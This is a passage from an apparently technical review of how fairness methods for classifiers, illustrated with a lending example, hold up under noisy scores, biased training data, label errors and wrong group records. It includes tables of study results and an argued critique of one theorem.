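In the worked example, group-specific thresholds become less fair than the common cut-off only when more than half of the decisions use a score drawn from somebody else. By then, both rules have lost more than half of their ability to separate people who will repay from those who won't. If q is the share of decisions that use somebody else's score, the gap between the true and false positive rates in each group is multiplied by 1 − q, whichever cut-offs the lender uses.

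Replacing half of the base model's decisions in the lender's original table with random draws from the pool of all decisions halves the demographic parity gap to 0.125, but it also lowers accuracy from 78% to 64%, little better than approving everyone. Few lenders would keep using the noisy model just because it was fairer.

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) uses a test called Fairea, which can detect this kind of empty fairness. Fairea replaces a random share of the base model's predictions with the most common class in the data. Repeating this with larger shares, up to 100%, gives a series of deliberately damaged models. A fairness method has a good trade-off only if it performs better than the line connecting these models on a plot of fairness against predictive performance.

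Most of the lender's applicants repay, so the most common class is repayment. Replacing a random 40% of the base model's decisions with approvals would reduce the demographic parity gap from 0.25 to 0.15 and accuracy from 78% to 71%. A fairness method that reaches a gap of 0.15 with accuracy below 71% is worse than this random replacement. Applying the same test at each noise level would show whether the correlation remover and exponentiated gradient do better than random replacement.

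*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* found that 254 of 308 experiments compared a fairness method with the original model, but only 13 included a random baseline.

The objection weakens the case against group-specific thresholds, but it doesn't show that old thresholds are safe. In the worked example where all scores are replaced, the common cut-off gives everyone a 50% chance of a loan, while the old thresholds give women a 67% chance and men a 33% chance. Neither rule predicts repayment, but the old thresholds also discriminate against men. If a lender's data feed failed unnoticed, the common cut-off would do less harm.

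### Refitting the thresholds

Outdated thresholds can be replaced with new ones chosen using noisy data. In the worked example with half of the scores replaced, cut-offs of about 0.23 for women and 0.77 for men again approve half of each group. As the share of replaced scores approaches 1, the difference between the groups' scores shrinks towards zero, and so does the correction for it, with both cut-offs approaching 0.5.

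Refitting the thresholds for demographic parity requires only the scores and groups of recent applicants. Refitting them for equalised odds or equal opportunity also requires outcomes, which a lender may not know for years and never learns for the applicants it refuses.

Small and colleagues do not compare old thresholds with refitted ones. The closest evidence is in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, where Asiaee and Aryan (2026) studied a change in how common positive outcomes are in each group, without adding noise. They prove that informative thresholds that satisfy demographic parity before such a change will generally violate it afterwards, unless the changes in the two groups cancel out.

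Asiaee and Aryan ran a synthetic experiment in which the share of positive outcomes rose from 30% to 50% in one group and fell from 50% to 30% in the other. They compared an unadjusted model, group-specific thresholds chosen to equalise approval rates, and their own method, which estimates the new shares from unlabeled data and corrects the scores. They selected thresholds on one sample and tested them on another. Their equalised odds gap is the sum of the between-group gaps in true positive and false positive rates.

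| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 |
| New thresholds, uncorrected scores | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 |
| New thresholds, corrected scores | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 |

The new thresholds removed most of the demographic parity gap but lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and correcting the scores first made almost no further difference. The equalised odds gap became five times as large, so refitting thresholds for one definition of fairness can greatly widen the gap under another.

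They also tested their method on Adult, resampling the data to change the share of high earners in each group. Under a moderate change, the unadjusted model had a demographic parity gap of 0.189 and an accuracy of 0.846. New thresholds on corrected scores reduced the gap to 0.013 and the accuracy to 0.821. When the groups' shares of high earners were further apart, the gap fell from 0.216 to 0.006, with an accuracy of 0.806.

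These results show that thresholds fitted to current data can be fair, but not how much refitting improves on old thresholds, because the unadjusted model used for comparison never had thresholds set for demographic parity. Resampling also preserves the relationship between features and outcomes within each group, whereas noise damages it. Refitted thresholds might therefore restore equal approval rates on noisy data just as well but lose much more accuracy.

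Refitting does not take many applicants. In Asiaee and Aryan's synthetic experiment, about 500 unlabeled cases per group were enough to bring the gap below 0.05. This is plausible because, if half of each group is approved, the difference between two approval rates measured on 500 people each has a standard error of about 0.03. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 would be much harder, because halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

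The lender also has to repeat the procedure whenever its data quality changes, including when it improves. If the lender fixed the fault that had replaced half of the scores but kept the cut-offs of 0.23 and 0.77, it would approve 41% of women and 59% of men.

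## Experiments and theorems on corrupted training data

Two large experiments tested how well fairness methods cope with errors in training data, with conflicting results. Islam and colleagues found that post-processing held up better than pre-processing and in-processing. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, found that reweighing and exponentiated gradient were stable, while several post-processing methods were not. The main reason for the difference is that Islam and colleagues mostly corrupted people's features, whereas Sharma and colleagues corrupted labels or removed people from one group.

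### Errors in the COMPAS records

Islam and colleagues tested 18 variants of 13 methods: five pre-processing, five in-processing and three post-processing. They damaged the COMPAS training data in three ways:

1. They swapped people's ages with their numbers of prior convictions.
2. They rescaled the numbers of prior convictions and added noise to the ages.
3. They deleted people's race and label, then filled the gaps with standard imputation software.

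Each time, the errors affected 50% of African-Americans and 10% of everyone else. Real errors can be just as uneven, as when African-American patients in the United States are more likely to attend clinics that keep less accurate records. This version of COMPAS has only three features besides race, so errors in age and prior convictions damage most of what a model can learn from.

The table shows the typical losses compared with training on undamaged data. "Target fairness" is the definition that a method tries to satisfy.

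| Methods | Loss of accuracy | Loss of target fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Post-processing, errors in age and prior convictions | not stated | not significant |
| Post-processing, race and labels imputed | 2–5% | 5–10% |
| Pre- and in-processing for demographic parity | 5–10% | up to 5% |
| Pre- and in-processing for equal error rates | 5–10% | 8–20% |

The fairness losses are larger than they look. For error rates, the fairness score is 1 minus the gap between groups, so a gap of 0.03 gives a score of 0.97. If that score falls by 8 to 20%, the gap grows to between 0.11 and 0.22.

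Some methods lost only 2 to 4% of their accuracy, including reweighing and an in-processing method by Kearns and colleagues that equalizes false positive rates across many subgroups. But their accuracy had less room to fall, because it was already low on undamaged data. Reweighing was about 61% accurate, compared with about 55% for predicting that nobody would be arrested again. Kearns and colleagues' method was 54% accurate and gave practically everyone the favorable prediction.

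Islam and colleagues suggest that methods for demographic parity were less affected by errors in the data because equal approval rates remain a valid target despite them. Equalizing error rates requires knowing which predictions are correct, which is impossible if the records are wrong.

Islam and colleagues say post-processing is robust because it doesn't use the features. This is only part of the explanation, because the base model does use them. Post-processing calculates its correction from the model's predictions on damaged records and then applies it to undamaged ones. If the damage makes the model miss more African-Americans in the training data than in the new data, the correction will be too large. This effect seems to have been small in the COMPAS experiment, perhaps because logistic regression gave the damaged columns less weight. It might be larger on other datasets, but they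 didn't repeat the experiment on any.

Post-processing also started from a worse position, since it was less accurate than the other two kinds on undamaged data. These are the cross-validated results on COMPAS, where a positive prediction means no new arrest:

| Method | Accuracy | True positive gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Reweighing | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
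| Exponentiated gradient for equalised odds | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Equalised odds post-processing | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reject-option classification | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Calibrated post-processing for equal opportunity | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Equalised odds post-processing had an average gap of 0.08, and a loss of 5 to 10% would raise it to between 0.13 and 0.17. An in-processing method that started with a gap of 0.02 and lost 8 to 20% would end up between 0.10 and 0.22. The more robust method is therefore not necessarily fairer on damaged data. This study used the weaker version of equalised odds post-processing, which starts from yes-or-no predictions.

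### 110 versions of biased training data

Sharma and colleagues used a model of biased data that Blum and Stangl proposed in 2019. It has three parameters, all of which concern the disadvantaged group:

- β₊ is the share of its positive cases that stay in the training data.
- β₋ is the share of its negative cases that stay.
- ν is the probability that a positive case gets a negative label.

Sharma and colleagues varied both β₊ and β₋ from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 100 combinations. In another ten settings, they varied ν from 0 to 0.9. They applied these 110 settings to Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and a synthetic dataset, five times each, and left the test data unchanged.

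The comparison covered nine methods: adaptive reweighing, ordinary reweighing, four in-processing methods and the three post-processing methods in the last table. Adaptive reweighing recalculates the weights repeatedly until the trained model satisfies a fairness constraint. The base model was logistic regression or a support vector machine.

Reweighing, adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient were the most stable methods, with error rates and fairness gaps that changed little between settings. On COMPAS, adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient also had smaller equalised odds gaps than ordinary reweighing. Equalised odds post-processing kept a stable gap on every dataset except German Credit. That exception means little, because the dataset's records of sex are unreliable, and at β₊ = 0.1 only a tenth of the people recorded as women with good credit remain in a training set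 of about 700 people.

Many of the other methods became less fair than an untreated model as the bias increased. The results of one in-processing method, the prejudice remover, were so extreme that they fell outside the plots. Ordinary logistic regression was relatively stable and often fairer than models trained with a fairness method. When trained on unbiased data, it often beat fairness methods trained on biased data in both accuracy and fairness.

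A method can be stable and still have a large gap, for example one that is always 0.20, so Sharma and colleagues also averaged the gaps over all 100 under-representation settings. Exponentiated gradient and adaptive reweighing, both trained for equalised odds, were often among the three best methods on this average for demographic parity and for equal opportunity.

### Why the rankings differ

The two studies used the same three post-processing methods, so different algorithms can't explain why this family performed well in one and badly in the other. Their results also agree on two methods. Equalised odds post-processing was fairly robust in both, and reweighing lost little accuracy even in the experiment that favored post-processing. The results differ mostly on reject-option classification and calibrated post-processing, probably because the type of corruption differed.

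Suppose the lender loses the records of 90% of the women who repaid. Of the original 200, 20 remain, and the lender's base model approves about 12 of them. Women's true positive rate is still 0.60, and their false positive rate hasn't changed either. A method that equalises these rates therefore still estimates the correct values, although the standard error of the true positive rate rises from 0.03 to 0.11.

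A method that enforces demographic parity on these records would overcorrect. The model approves 32 of the 220 women left in the records, or 15%, when the true rate is 35%. If the women's ROC curve is a straight line between (0.40, 0.80) and (1, 1), raising the recorded rate to the men's 60% would mean approving about 72% of women in the real population, creating a gap of 0.12 in the women's favor.

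Reject-option classification usually aims at demographic parity, so it is exposed to this problem. Calibrated post-processing assumes that scores match people's real chances of repayment. If the lender retrained its model on the remaining records, women's scores would be far too low, because only 9% of the women in those records repaid, compared with half of women in reality.

Errors in age or prior convictions don't change how many people in each group have each label, so they cause neither problem. They do make the model worse, and no fairness method in these experiments corrects errors in features.

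Reweighing has the opposite strengths. It partly compensates for missing people, but not for a wrong age. In the lender's reduced records, each of the 20 remaining women who repaid gets a weight of 5.6, so together they count as much as 113 people. This raises their share of the training data from 2% to 14%. If the lender reweighed its complete records, women who repaid would make up 24%.

### Wrong labels do more harm than missing people

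Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared how under-representation and label bias affect models trained without any fairness method. To simulate under-representation, they removed a random share of the disadvantaged group from the training data, regardless of label. To simulate label bias, they changed a share of the group's positive labels to negative. They tested every model on unaltered data and repeated each run ten times.

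The table shows equal opportunity gaps for logistic regression in the first six rows and for neural networks on the two medical image datasets. The last column measures how well the other features predict group membership, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Unaltered | 80% of the group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | 80% of positive labels changed | Group predictable from features |
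|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Violent crime in US communities, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Employment (US census survey), ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| German Credit, age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
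| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.89 |

Removing 80% of the group hardly changed the gap anywhere. Removing the whole group significantly increased the gap only for sex in Adult, to 0.21, and in the chest X-rays, to 0.06. Changing 20% of the positive labels significantly increased the gap in four of the eight rows.

Randomly removing examples from the training data doesn't change how features relate to outcomes. If income and debts predict repayment in the same way for both sexes, a model trained mostly on men also works for women. Wrong labels, however, do change the relationship between features and outcomes in the training data.

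The damage was greatest where the features reveal the group. A model that can identify women, directly or indirectly, learns that women with a given income rarely repay, and it rejects only those women. If it can't identify women, it learns that everyone with that income is a little less likely to repay, so it rejects more men too. A fairness gap doesn't measure harm that falls equally on both groups. In the employment data, for example, the gap barely widened because the true positive rate fell for both.

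Ceccon and colleagues also removed the whole disadvantaged group after changing 20% of its positive labels. In six of the eight rows, the gap was smaller without the group than with it. They conclude that adding people with unreliable labels can do more harm than good. The evidence is weak, because only the result for marital status in Adult was clearly larger than the variation between runs. They also warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect collecting data on disadvantaged groups, and recommend reserving scarce, reliable data for testing.

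Their finding doesn't contradict the instability that Sharma and colleagues observed when a group was under-represented. Suppose half of the women in a lender's records repaid their loans. If the lender loses 90% of all women's records at random, the share who repaid stays at about half. If it instead loses 90% of the records of women who repaid and keeps the rest, the share falls to about 9%, and women look like bad credit risks.

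Even then, wrong labels do more damage than missing records. Suppose the lender's model knows each applicant's sex and approves anyone whose chance of repayment, according to the data, exceeds 50%. If half of the women who repaid are missing from the data, every woman's odds of repayment appear to be half their true value, and the model approves only women with a true chance above 67%. If those women are instead recorded as not having repaid, even a woman who is certain to repay appears to have only a 50% chance, so the model approves no women.

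### Correcting the labels before training

If wrong labels are the main problem, one solution is to find and correct them. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, tested six general correction methods on standard datasets after adding label errors that depended on the group. One method, which changes labels to match those of similar people, reduced discrimination the most but made predictions worse. The best compromise was a hybrid that changes a doubtful label only when two very different models predict the same new label.

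*Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) takes the groups into account when choosing which labels to change. It builds on ordering-based noise correction, which trains a collection of classifiers, has them vote on each case, ranks the labels by how decisively the vote goes against them, and changes those at the top. *Fair-OBNC* goes through the same ranking but changes a label only if this brings the groups' shares of positive labels closer together.

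The researchers used data on bank account applications, where a positive label means fraud and about 1% of applications are fraudulent. They shuffled the age column so that the age groups wouldn't differ at the start, then changed labels only among applicants aged 50 or over. The table shows the labels after correction when 20% of the honest applicants in this group had been mislabeled as fraudsters. The figures are averages over 50 random settings of each method, so a well-tuned method might do better.

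| Correction | Honest applicants aged 50 or over with a fraud label | Honest applicants under 50 with a fraud label | Fraudsters with an honest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordering-based noise correction | 16.9% | 19.0% | 90.9% |
| Massaging | 10.2% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| Fair-OBNC | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.0% |

Massaging, the relabeling method by Kamiran and Calders, made the groups equal by clearing half of the wrongly flagged older applicants and wrongly flagging an equal share of the younger ones. About 90% of all labels were correct afterwards, the same as with no correction, compared with 92% for *Fair-OBNC*. *Fair-OBNC* also balanced the groups partly by adding errors to the younger group, which had none before.

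Models trained on each version of the labels then flagged the 1% of new applicants with the highest scores. With massaging, everyone flagged was in the younger group at every noise level. Massaging had relabeled the younger applicants who looked most like fraudsters, so the model learned to give such people the highest scores. Demographic parity was therefore as bad as it could be, although the training labels were almost perfectly balanced.

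*Fair-OBNC* and prevalence sampling did best, though they detected a slightly smaller share of fraud. Prevalence sampling adds or removes rows until the groups have equal shares of positive labels, which is also the aim of reweighing. The result therefore supports the findings of Sharma and colleagues and suggests that simply changing how much each row counts can work as well as an elaborate search for wrong labels.

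Methods that changed or dropped features linked to age had no effect, probably because the shuffling had already removed any such link. For the same reason, deleting the age column would have been enough to make the model treat both groups alike. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too simple for real data, in which other features often reveal the group.

### When a fairness constraint undoes the bias

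Fairness constraints usually reduce accuracy somewhat, but on biased data they can increase it. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved this in *Recovering from Biased Data*, which introduced the bias model with β and ν. According to Sharma and colleagues' summary, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data is also the most accurate classifier on unbiased data. When the bias is under-representation, this also holds for equalised odds but not for demographic parity.

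Suppose 400 men and 200 women have borrowed from a lender. Half of each group are reliable, with a 90% chance of repaying, and the other half have a 10% chance. The lender can tell the two types apart. Its best rule is to approve only the reliable borrowers, which is right 90% of the time.

Now suppose 60% of the women who repaid are recorded as defaulters. Even among the reliable women, only 36 of 100 appear to have repaid, so a model trained only for accuracy refuses every woman. Its true accuracy is 77%.

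Equal opportunity rules this out, since it would give women a true positive rate of 0 and men one of 0.90. The lender could satisfy the constraint by refusing everybody, but this would produce 240 apparent mistakes. Approving the reliable borrowers of both sexes produces 108 and also satisfies the constraint, because it approves 36 of the 40 women recorded as having repaid, also a rate of 0.90. Under the constraint, the lender therefore chooses the best rule, and accuracy returns to 90%.

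Whether this works depends on how the best rule looks in the biased records:

| Rate under the best rule | Men | Women, 60% of repayments recorded as defaults | Women, 90% of those who repaid missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| True positives | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positives | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Only the true positive rates match in both cases. Demographic parity would exclude the best rule when women are missing, and equalised odds would exclude it when labels are wrong.

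The example also needs some favorable conditions. The best rule must satisfy equal opportunity in reality, or the constraint will exclude it even on perfect data. For instance, if the most accurate model possible were the lender's base model in the earlier table, which approves 60% of the women and 80% of the men who repay, no equal opportunity constraint could recover it. The wrong labels must also be unrelated to the features within the group, or the recorded true positive rate would be wrong too. Finally, the affected group can't be too large. With the same error rates but about three times as many women as men, refusing everybody would produce the fewest apparent mistakes.

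Sharma and colleagues cite Blum and Stangl's theory as their reason for training exponentiated gradient with an equalised odds constraint. The example suggests that this constraint is a good choice when people are missing from the training data but a doubtful one when labels are wrong, yet the method was stable in both cases. They leave a theoretical explanation of its stability to future work.

### A guarantee for reweighing

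For reweighing, Sharma and colleagues do offer a theorem. Let D be the unbiased population and D_β the population after a random removal that leaves only a share β of one combination of group and label. L is any non-negative loss, and L′ is the loss after reweighing. Let α be the size of the smallest of the four combinations of group and label in D, divided by the size of the largest. Then for every classifier f

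(α²/4) · E_D[L(f)] ≤ E_{D_β}[L′(f)] ≤ (4/α) · E_D[L(f)]

The key step in the proof is that the expected reweighed loss equals

Σ P′(Y = y) · P′(A = a) · E[L(f) | Y = y, A = a]

where P′ refers to the biased data and the sum runs over the four combinations. The removal is random within a combination, so it doesn't change the average loss there. It changes only how much each combination counts, and the weights keep that within limits. In the lender's records, the women who repaid would still count for about 12.5% of the total loss if almost all of them were missing.

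The bounds don't depend on β, so they hold however many people are missing, but they are loose. In the lender's records, the four combinations contain 200, 200, 400 and 200 people, so α is 0.5, and the reweighed loss can be anywhere from one sixteenth of the true loss to eight times the true loss.

A second theorem concerns the classifier ĝ that minimizes the reweighed loss on N biased training cases. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

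E_D[L(ĝ)] ≤ (16/(α³β)) · √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) + (16/α³) · E_D[L(f*)]

where f* is the best possible classifier for the unbiased population. The first term reflects sampling error and disappears as N grows. To keep it below 0.05 with 95% confidence, a lender with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 would need about 1.2 billion records.

The second term doesn't disappear. For α = 0.5, the factor 16/α³ is 128, so if the best possible classifier misclassifies 1% of borrowers, the theorem allows an error rate of up to 128%, which rules out nothing. In Adult, α is about 0.08 and the factor is about 33,000. Even with four combinations of equal size, the theorem would be useful only if the best classifier's error rate were below 6.25%.

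The formula for the reweighed loss is therefore more informative than the final bound. The formula applies only when people are missing from the data, because wrong labels put some people in the wrong combination and change the average losses. It also concerns accuracy rather than fairness. Sharma and colleagues point out that the loss could include an unfairness penalty, but ordinary reweighing has none.

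### Worst-case errors

The errors in these experiments follow simple random patterns. Theorists also study worst-case noise, where a small share of the training records contains the most damaging errors possible. Their results show how much a method can guarantee when only the error rate is known.

In *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022) calculate how few errors can cancel an equal opportunity constraint. They assume that the learner knows the whole distribution of the data, has unlimited computing power, and chooses the most accurate classifier that is perfectly fair on the recorded data. The classifier doesn't use the protected attribute. Errors can affect labels and recorded groups but not features.

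Let h be the unique most accurate classifier without a constraint. Among people with a positive label, let p and q be the shares of the whole population who are women that h refuses and approves, and let r and s be the corresponding shares for men. The smallest share of records that must be wrong for the learner to choose h is

C = |ps − qr| / max(p + r, q + s)

For the lender's base model, p is 0.08, q is 0.12, r is 0.08 and s is 0.32, so C is 0.036, or 36 errors in 1,000 records. If 36 women who repaid but whom the model refuses are recorded as men, the recorded true positive rate becomes 73% for both sexes. The constraint then has no effect, and the real gap of 0.20 remains. If 36 randomly chosen records had the wrong sex instead, the recorded gap would still be about 0.18, and the learner would correct most of the real gap.

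Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, study training data in which a random subset of records contains worst-case errors, which can affect features, labels and group membership. They prove that for some populations every learner can produce an excessively unfair classifier, however much data it has, and that the problem gets worse as the smaller group gets rarer.

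If 2% of a lender's borrowers are women and another 2% of its records wrongly describe women, half of its records about women are false. Collecting ten times as many records doesn't help, because the number of false records also grows tenfold.

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* that corrupted data does less harm if the learner may use randomized classifiers. They prove that the loss of accuracy under demographic parity is then at most proportional to m, the share of corrupted records, which is the best any learner can do even without a fairness constraint. Under equal opportunity the loss is at most proportional to √m, and no learner can improve on that in general. Ignoring constant factors, corrupting 1% of records would lower accuracy by about 1 percentage point under demographic parity and 10 points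 under equal opportunity. For learners that must pick one classifier from a fixed set, the loss can be large even when m is tiny.

Randomization helps because it allows small corrections. If women are a share P of the population and false records are a share m of the data, the false records can shift women's recorded approval rate by about m/P. A randomized classifier can compensate by overriding that fraction of its decisions about women, which is only about m of all its decisions. A learner that cannot randomize may have no classifier only slightly different from the best one, so it may have to choose a much worse one to satisfy the constraint. Corrupted data reduces accuracy more under equal opportunity because this constraint counts only the women who repaid. If they are rare, a few false records can shift their approval rate a lot, and the learner has to override many decisions about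 other women too.

The experiments by Sharma and colleagues partly fit this theory. Exponentiated gradient, which returns a random mix of classifiers, was among the most stable methods, while grid search, a related deterministic method, was very unstable. They suggest that randomness may help when data are biased. But grid search also tries only a limited set of penalties, so it may have missed the good classifiers.

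## Errors in the recorded group membership

Records of race or sex can be wrong for many reasons besides false answers from people who fear discrimination. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, note that people also change their answers about religion or sexual orientation to what seems socially acceptable, and that old records go out of date. Laws and social norms stop many lenders and employers from asking about group membership. According to Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, organizations then have people or software guess it from names, locations or photographs. Software can also fill gaps in existing records, as in the COMPAS experiment by Islam and colleagues.

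Some errors are deliberate. In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) suggest that a data owner could protect privacy by flipping each person's recorded group with a fixed probability and publishing that probability. Users of the data then know the error rate exactly, which is rarely true of accidental errors.

Errors in recorded group membership can affect group-specific thresholds both when the lender sets each group's threshold and when it chooses which threshold to apply to a new applicant.

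### Wrong records when the lender sets the rules

In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) analyze errors in the records used to set the rules. They assume that the lender knows every new applicant's true group. They study the weaker version of the method, which uses only the base model's yes-or-no decisions.

Their result needs two assumptions:

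1. Among people with the same true group and the same outcome, errors in the recorded group are unrelated to the base model's decisions.
2. For each outcome, the error rates of the two groups add up to no more than 1.

Among the borrowers who repaid, let w₀ be the share of men among those recorded as women, and w₁ the share of women among those recorded as men. Let d₀ be the final chance of approval for a woman the base model approves, minus the chance for a woman it refuses. Let d₁ be the same difference for men. The true positive gap that remains after post-processing is

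remaining gap = original gap × |d₀w₀ + d₁w₁|

d₀ and d₁ are each at most 1 in absolute value, so the remaining gap is at most w₀ + w₁ times the original. By the second assumption, w₀ + w₁ is at most 1. The same argument applies to the false positive gap, with the shares calculated among defaulters. Post-processing with faulty records therefore can't widen either gap.

Suppose 20% of the lender's past borrowers have the wrong sex in their records. Of the 200 women who repaid, 40 appear as men, and of the 400 men who repaid, 80 appear as women. So w₀ is 80/240 = 1/3 and w₁ is 40/360 = 1/9. The original gap of 0.20 shrinks to at most 0.20 × 4/9 = 0.089. With equal numbers of women and men among those who repaid, the limit would be 0.08.

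The exact figure is 0.083. Because each recorded group is a mixture, the true positive rates appear to be 0.67 for women and 0.78 for men, a gap of only 0.11, so the lender corrects too little. It refuses a random 12% of the men the base model approves and approves 4% of the women the model refuses. With correct records, it would have refused 22% of those men and approved 6% of those women.

The table extends the example to errors in new applications, which Awasthi and colleagues leave to future work. It assumes that these errors also affect 20% of people at random.

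| Wrong records | True positive gap | False positive gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no post-processing | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 20% of new applicants | 0.069 | 0.034 | 0.72 |
| 20% of past borrowers | 0.083 | 0.037 | 0.74 |
| 20% of both | 0.123 | 0.059 | 0.75 |

Errors at both stages undo more than half of the correction, but the lender is still fairer than with the base model. Experiments sometimes omit this case too. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026), for example, flips the recorded sex in 20% of Adult's training rows but leaves the test rows unchanged.

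Accuracy rises in the table because a weaker correction changes fewer of the base model's decisions. Awasthi and colleagues prove that errors in past records never reduce accuracy if the four combinations of group and outcome are equally common, every combination has the same error rate of at most 50%, and the base model is better than chance in both groups. In one of their simulations where the combinations were not equally common, the share of wrong decisions rose from 0.400 to 0.407.

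Awasthi and colleagues also tested guessed groups on a drug-use survey of 1,885 people, predicting each person's gender from two personality scores with a 40% error rate. For amphetamine use, post-processing with the guesses reduced the true positive gap from 0.085 to 0.076 and the false positive gap from 0.106 to 0.065. For cannabis, the true positive gap hardly changed and the false positive gap rose from 0.052 to 0.073. They attribute this to the small sample, which is plausible, since they had only about 630 people to set the rules. With 40% errors and groups of equal size, the theorem implies a reduction of only a fifth anyway.

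### Errors related to the decisions

A counterexample by Awasthi and colleagues shows that the guarantee depends heavily on the independence assumption. In the example, two groups are the same size, and half of each has a positive outcome. The base model approves 65% of the people with positive outcomes in group 0 and 60% of those in group 1, and it approves nobody with a negative outcome. The records list 15% of the people in group 0 whom the model wrongly refuses as members of group 1.

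Only 1.3% of all records are wrong, but these errors list refused people from group 0 as members of group 1. The true positive rates therefore appear to be 0.69 for group 0 and 0.57 for group 1, so post-processing refuses a random 17% of the approved people in group 0. This lowers group 0's real rate to 0.54 and changes the real gap from 0.05 in its favor to 0.06 against it.

Errors of this kind could arise if the lender guessed sex from income and occupation and used the same two features to predict repayment. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that guessing race from surnames would be safer when the base model relies on income. The assumption would still fail if, within one racial group, people with less typical surnames also had higher incomes.

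Awasthi and colleagues also tested the assumption on COMPAS and Adult. Flipping people's recorded groups at random gave results similar to their simulations. When they flipped the groups only of people whose outcome the base model had predicted wrongly, the gap on Adult grew sharply even at moderate error rates. A lender therefore needs to know which people have the wrong group recorded, as well as how many.

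### The flaw in Small and colleagues' Theorem 2

Small and colleagues build on this result in their analysis of threshold optimisation. Their Theorem 2 describes errors in the recorded group with a strength k between 0 (none) and 1 (maximum), and gives two bounds:

(1 − k)(d₀ + d₁) × original gap ≤ remaining gap ≤ c × original gap

Here A′ is the recorded group, and

c = |d₀| / P(Y = 1, A′ = 0) + |d₁| / P(Y = 1, A′ = 1)

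The lower bound is false. With perfect records, k is 0, and the lender's rules have d₀ = 0.94 and d₁ = 0.78. The theorem then implies a remaining gap of at least 0.34. But these rules equalise the true positive rates exactly, so the gap is 0.

One of the proof's two mistakes is that it replaces w₁ in the formula from Awasthi and colleagues with 1 − w₁, the share of correct records among the people recorded as men. This mistake alone produces a gap even when every record is correct.

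The other mistake is in the calculation of the shares. By definition,

P(A = 1 | Y = y, A′ = a) = P(A = 1, Y = y, A′ = a) / P(Y = y, A′ = a)

Small and colleagues replace the numerator with 1 − k. In the example with 20% errors, 80 of the 1,000 borrowers are men who repaid but are recorded as women, so the numerator is 0.08. If k is the error rate, 1 − k is 0.80, and dividing that by 0.24 gives a "probability" of 3.3. No other reading of k makes the step correct in general. The four such numerators, one for each combination of outcome and recorded group, add up to the share of men in the population, so they can't all equal 1 − k unless k is at least 0.75.

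The upper bound still holds, because w₀ and w₁ are at most 1 and dividing by a probability can't make a number smaller. But it adds nothing to the exact formula by Awasthi and colleagues, and it is often useless. In the example with 20% errors, the bound is 1.28, although no gap can exceed 1. The conclusion that the gap depends on both the errors and the probabilities in the rules also holds, but it follows directly from the exact formula. The gap starts at 0 and tends to grow as records get worse, whereas the factor 1 − k wrongly implies that it shrinks.

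Neither Small and colleagues' experiments nor their Theorem 3, about very noisy scores, relies on Theorem 2. If their noise affected recorded sex, it made at most about 5% of the records wrong. In the lender's example, that many errors among new applicants would create a true positive gap of only 0.017, so errors in recorded sex probably explain little of the larger gaps Small and colleagues found.

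### Rules that ignore the group

Errors in the recorded group do less harm if the final classifier doesn't use the group. Lamy and colleagues prove that for such a classifier

recorded gap = (1 − w₀ − w₁) × true gap

provided the errors depend only on the true group. For demographic parity, the shares w₀ and w₁ refer to all borrowers. With 20% errors, 120 of the 440 borrowers recorded as women are men, and 80 of the 560 recorded as men are women. The factor is 0.58, so the base model's gap of 0.25 appears to be 0.146.

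If such a classifier has a recorded gap of exactly 0, its true gap is also 0, whereas post-processing with the same error rate in past records left a gap of 0.083. This is an advantage of in-processing methods such as exponentiated gradient, but a smaller recorded gap is harder to distinguish from chance.

A lender that wants to keep the true gap below 0.05 must tighten its limit on the recorded gap to 0.029. Lamy and colleagues' method adds only this adjustment to ordinary fair training. They flipped race for 15% of the people in COMPAS and trained classifiers with a modified version of exponentiated gradient. The true gap stayed close to the target with the adjusted limit but was well above it with the original one. The results are averages of only three runs.

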